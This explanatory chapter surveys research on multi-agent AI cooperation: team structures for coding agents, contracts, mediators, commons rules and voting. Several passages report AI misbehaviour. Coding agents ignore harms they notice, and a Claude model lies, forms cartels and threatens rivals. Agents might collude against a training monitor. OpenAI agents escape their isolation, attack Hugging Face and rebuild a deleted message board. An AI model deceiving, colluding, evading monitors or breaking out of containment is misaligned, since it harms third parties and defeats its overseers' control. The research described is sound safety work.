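An agent's own design can protect it from exploitation. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, whoever wrote that program. But cooperation also depends on the other agent. If the other program always advertises, no design of the first agent can make it hold back.

Cooperative programs differ greatly in how closely the two sides have to match. The exact-copy program needs a partner with identical code. FairBot needs only a partner whose code it can read and whose cooperation it can prove, so designers who have never met can build agents that work together. In a bargaining problem, the agents also need compatible demands, or at least a safe improvement that both accept. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs don't determine which of several good outcomes to choose.

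If the shops can read each other's code, the advertising dilemma need not be a structural failure. One shop can switch to PrudentBot without losing anything, and its rival then gains 2 by switching too, so improving the agents one at a time is enough. But someone first has to give the shops a way to exchange code and to check that each program they read is the one that will run.

A crash in Chicken isn't structural either, because one agent can prevent it by swerving, which also saves its own principal from the worst result. But each principal would rather have the other's agent swerve.

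## What can rules and roles around the agents achieve?

Two shops can use readable programs to avoid an advertising war only if someone gives them a trustworthy way to exchange code. Providing one changes the interaction without changing the agents. Who can make such a change depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases. One organisation may run every agent and set all the rules. Several organisations may put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Agents may also meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority.

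### Reorganising a team of coders

A company that runs all its own agents has the most freedom to rearrange them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested what this can achieve with the teams described earlier, in which a manager split a program among eight coders. These teams usually built less safe programs than a single agent did. The researchers kept the models the same and changed how the team worked, with about 30 runs of each arrangement for each model. The main changes were:

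- Group chat: all nine agents could talk to one another.
- Review: a coder could finish a task only after a reviewer approved the work. The reviewer was a specialist, another coder or the manager, and in some versions had to consider the safety of the whole program.
- Shared responsibility: every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program.
- Safety lead: one coder had this responsibility, with permission to change any file.
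- Safety document: the manager wrote down what a safe program had to achieve before dividing up the work.

The table shows how many percentage points safer some of these arrangements were than the ordinary team, on average across five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
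| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The averages don't show how widely the results differed between models. Group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points, nearly closing its 59-point gap, but lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3. A safety lead without a document made Opus 4.1's news program about 6 points less safe. No review arrangement reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had to think about safety.

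Only combining a safety lead with a document worked reliably. On the news task, this brought every model's teams to no more than about 4 points below the single agent, except for Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind. The consultancy tasks had an equivalent role, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, adding this lead alone raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

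The arrangement can't remove the conflict between safety and cost that the researchers built into these tasks. On the sepsis task, the lead and the document made the teams more willing to exceed the budget than to miss patients.

### Why nobody checked the whole program

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where team members leave a problem that any of them would have dealt with alone. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw it do harm, and tried to fix it. In the ordinary teams, an agent noticed the harm in only 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs. With Mythos Preview, no ordinary news team noticed it. Agents that saw a problem and didn't act on it sometimes wrote that someone else should fix it or that it didn't need fixing, while others didn't mention it.

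To see how much the agents' behaviour mattered, the researchers compared runs in which the agents had behaved alike. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 18.4 after they controlled for testing, to 16.8 after they also controlled for noticing harm, and to 3.9 after they also controlled for trying to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Among runs where an agent noticed harm, those where one tried to fix it scored about 36 points higher than those where none did.

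On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, so something else was making those teams worse. Teams with a safety document didn't test their programs more often, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document helped by making each coder more cautious about its own part. This may be why having the document as well as a safety lead helped.

The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they can conclude that the arrangements caused the differences in safety. They can't conclude the same about testing and fixing, because the agents chose whether to test and fix. A team that was doing well for some other reason may also have been more likely to test.

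### A new role or a better instruction?

These results show that the arrangement matters when the models stay the same, which gives the structural account some support. But the sepsis failure probably isn't structural in the sense defined earlier. Coders in the ordinary teams could already run the whole program and edit files in the shared workspace. The safety lead received an instruction and permission to use those tools more widely. A coder that did the same on its own initiative could have made the program just as safe.

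The wording of the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the gap didn't reliably close when every coder received much the same instruction. It seems to matter that one particular agent has the job. Training every coder to take charge could also lead eight agents to rewrite one another's files and interfere with one another's work. Copies of one model need something outside them to determine which one acts, just as the dining philosophers used their seat numbers to determine which fork to take first.

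Giving an agent a title isn't enough either. Having a chief executive made little difference to the game-building groups that Anthropic tested. The safety lead had a much narrower job, and it could measure the result by running the program.

### Giving one agent the last word

Putting one agent in charge also has some support from theory. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call an agent responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

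Naumov and Tao study procedures in which agents act in turn and see all the earlier moves. They prove that two agents can always avoid diffuse responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, meaning that it can force any possible outcome from the start. With more agents, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which one agent always gets the power to decide, though the agents' moves may determine which one.

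Suppose a program goes into use only if a coder submits it and a reviewer approves it. If the program turns out to be harmful, either agent could have stopped it, so they can share responsibility. The only way to avoid this is to let one of them make the whole decision, and even that may not be enough if the other keeps some power. Congress can pass or kill any bill by itself, so it is a dictator in this sense, but it can still share responsibility with the president, who has a veto.

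The theorem does not apply to secret ballots because the voters act simultaneously. But when three or more agents decide by majority, no single agent can prevent a result, so by this definition nobody is responsible for it. That is unlikely to satisfy a company that wants someone to be responsible for its software.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't predict their findings, because it concerns which agents could have prevented an outcome, while they measured which agents tried to. A single decision-maker also has a drawback, since nobody can overrule it when it makes a mistake.

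### Contracts and mediators

Rival companies can sign contracts, even though they can't appoint a safety lead over each other's agents. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents that learn by trial and error make contracts with each other. These contracts transfer rewards between agents based on their actions, without changing the total reward. In one example, an agent that defects transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other.

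A payment of this size would also stop the two shops from advertising. It works like the fine described earlier, except that the rival receives the money.

In one of the simulated worlds, agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. A selfish agent won't agree to a contract that only obliges it to clean the river, because the others would get apples without doing the work. It may agree if the others pay it. Learning agents that could sign contracts with such payments achieved close to the highest possible total reward in several environments.

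Contracts also work well for language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas. When the agents played once and could not make agreements, every model always defected. The study then tried contracts, mediators, repeated play with one partner, and records of how each player had treated earlier partners. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play became much less effective when partners kept changing.

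A mediator publishes in advance how it will act for anyone who hands it their decision. In the case of the two shops, it could promise not to advertise for either if both sign up, and to advertise for a shop that signs up alone. A shop that signs up then earns 3 if its rival does too, and otherwise earns the same as it would by advertising.

These results are better evidence for the structural account than those from the coding teams. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, and models that defected without a mechanism often cooperated when one was in place. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models spread, cooperation under these mechanisms became more common. So making the models more selfish, or better at serving their principals, needn't undermine this kind of cooperation.

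Real contracts rarely cover everything that might happen. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between equilibrium and the best outcome. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can close it, so the design of the agents still matters.

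Contracts written in ordinary language can cover more cases, but their meaning may be unclear. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment on this trade-off, in which language models negotiate contracts either in ordinary language or in a form that a program can check. Even a complete contract can leave the bargaining losses described by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

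### Rules for a shared resource

Contracts become harder to arrange as the number of agents grows, for instance when hundreds of them share a computing cluster. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on how people manage shared resources. She found irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests that their users had sustained for centuries. The successful communities tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, monitoring, and sanctions that started small and grew with repeated or serious offences.

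The four households in the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had almost no rules or roles of this kind. A nightly quota of about 2.29 kWh per household would have protected the reserve even at the slowest regrowth rate.

A quota also needs enforcement. Suppose a household gains 1 by breaking it and a meter catches half of all violations. The fine has to be more than 2 to make cheating unprofitable. Reid and colleagues warn that without shared quotas, monitoring and sanctions, agents that hold back will lose out to agents that don't.

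*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement against collusion. Pairs of simulated firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. Without intervention, they often divided the market between them. In a second version, the firms' instructions included a ban on collusion. In a third, a separate program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and applied penalties from a published list, which also included a way for firms to return to good standing.

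Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of those with enforcement. A written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. However, the simulation gave the enforcing program complete and accurate public data on the market, which made enforcement easier than it would be for a real regulator.

Some sanctions that work on people may not work on AI agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with penalties that rise from a warning to slower access, suspended privileges and finally a ban. An agent with no memory between sessions can't learn from a past penalty. Slower access still limits the damage such an agent can do, and its operator can look up the penalty and fix the agent.

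An agent might escape a ban by returning under a new name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) therefore recommends standard identities and registries for agents. It also recommends tests of how agents behave together and automatic ways to contain them.

Agents can also enforce rules by choosing their partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites an experiment in which a reputation system and the ability to cut ties with defectors raised the cooperation rate from 19% to 85%. But a mistaken report could then isolate an honest agent. Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that sanctions should be proportionate and reversible, and that researchers should test both how much a group cooperates and how well it recovers from a failure.

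### The same rule with different models

A rule that makes one group of agents safer can endanger another. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) designed a game in which three agents together had to contribute a set amount from their own resources. If they fell short, a rule determined which of them, if any, were eliminated. Chen tried five rules with seven models in 228 versions of the game. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

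Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6, and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach it without the third. If the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can withhold their contributions until it is eliminated, and then contribute. When GPT-5.1 agents were told that the poorest agent would lose, they eliminated it in 81% of single-round games. When they weren't told who would lose, they eliminated it in 22%, although the payoffs were the same. In repeated games, hiding the rule stopped protecting the poorest agent, because the agents worked out the rule from who was eliminated.

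No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four of the other six models. A company that upgrades its model may therefore have to test its rules again. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly argues that principles from human institutions are hypotheses to test on AI agents, since these principles may not work the same way for them.

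### Voting

Agents with different principals could choose their rules by voting. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a voting rule gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly in some situation if it doesn't use chance, allows at least three possible winners, and doesn't let a single voter decide.

Suppose three agents vote on plans A, B and C. The plan with the most votes wins, and A wins if there is a tie.

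| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, each plan gets one vote and A, the third voter's least favourite, wins. If the third voter votes for B instead, which it prefers to A, B wins by two votes to one. An agent that always voted honestly would leave its principal worse off here. A different voting rule might prevent this particular manipulation, but by the theorem it would allow another.

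The theorem doesn't show that manipulation is common or harmful. A voter may need to know how the others will vote to gain by lying, and in this example the lie leads to a plan that two of the three voters prefer to A. With only two options, no voter can gain by lying in a majority vote. Agents that share the same ranking of outcomes have no reason to lie about it, so the problem mainly concerns agents with different goals.

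### Remedies that work against each other

A measure that prevents one kind of failure can encourage another. A private channel helps coding agents divide their work, but it also helps selling agents agree on a minimum price. Public sales data makes it easier for a regulator to detect a cartel, but also for the cartel's members to detect cheating among themselves. A company can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing measures that suit the relationship between the agents. Its own coding agents need a way to talk, while agents that sell for competing firms usually don't need one.

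Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes similar conflicts in training. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents during the attack on Hugging Face. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could make it more independent, but might also encourage it to exaggerate that contribution or hide its work from teammates.

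Training agents to resist exploitation can make them more aggressive. Anthropic trained one Claude model for business tasks and for dealing with hostile agents. In a simulated vending business, the model then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. This behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, after Anthropic removed that training. Anderson doubts that using another model as a monitor during training would solve the problem. If bad behaviour still earns high rewards, agents may learn to hide it or to collude against the monitor.

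### Does aligning a group only move the problem?

Großmann has a more general objection to fixing the group instead of the agent. If aligned agents need further work to become an aligned team, that team will need further work when it deals with other teams, customers and governments. Alignment then has to be established again at each level. For example, a company could stop its pricing agents from colluding with one another, but the team could still collude with a rival's.

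The objection is a good reason not to treat a safe team as proof of a safe market. But some limits carry over from one level to the next. If each of ten agents can spend at most $100 a day, together they can't spend more than $1,000. Four fishing fleets with quotas of 2.5 each can't catch more than 10 in total. These limits hold without anyone having to predict how the agents will interact.

Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. He argues for continuously monitoring how AI systems affect society, with developers and institutions ready to respond together to harm. He also wants the people who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable. If agents flooded a public office with applications, for instance, the office and the agents' developers could work together to limit them. This wouldn't guarantee safety, but it could stop a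 failure at one level from spreading to the next.

A limit restricts only the quantity it applies to, so ten agents that each stay within their budget could still together buy the parts of something dangerous. The Cosmos Institute essay *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* (2026) argues for this kind of institutional design but concedes that models still need to be aligned.

Limits also fail if agents can get around them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got around their isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. According to Anderson, OpenAI had wiped the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.
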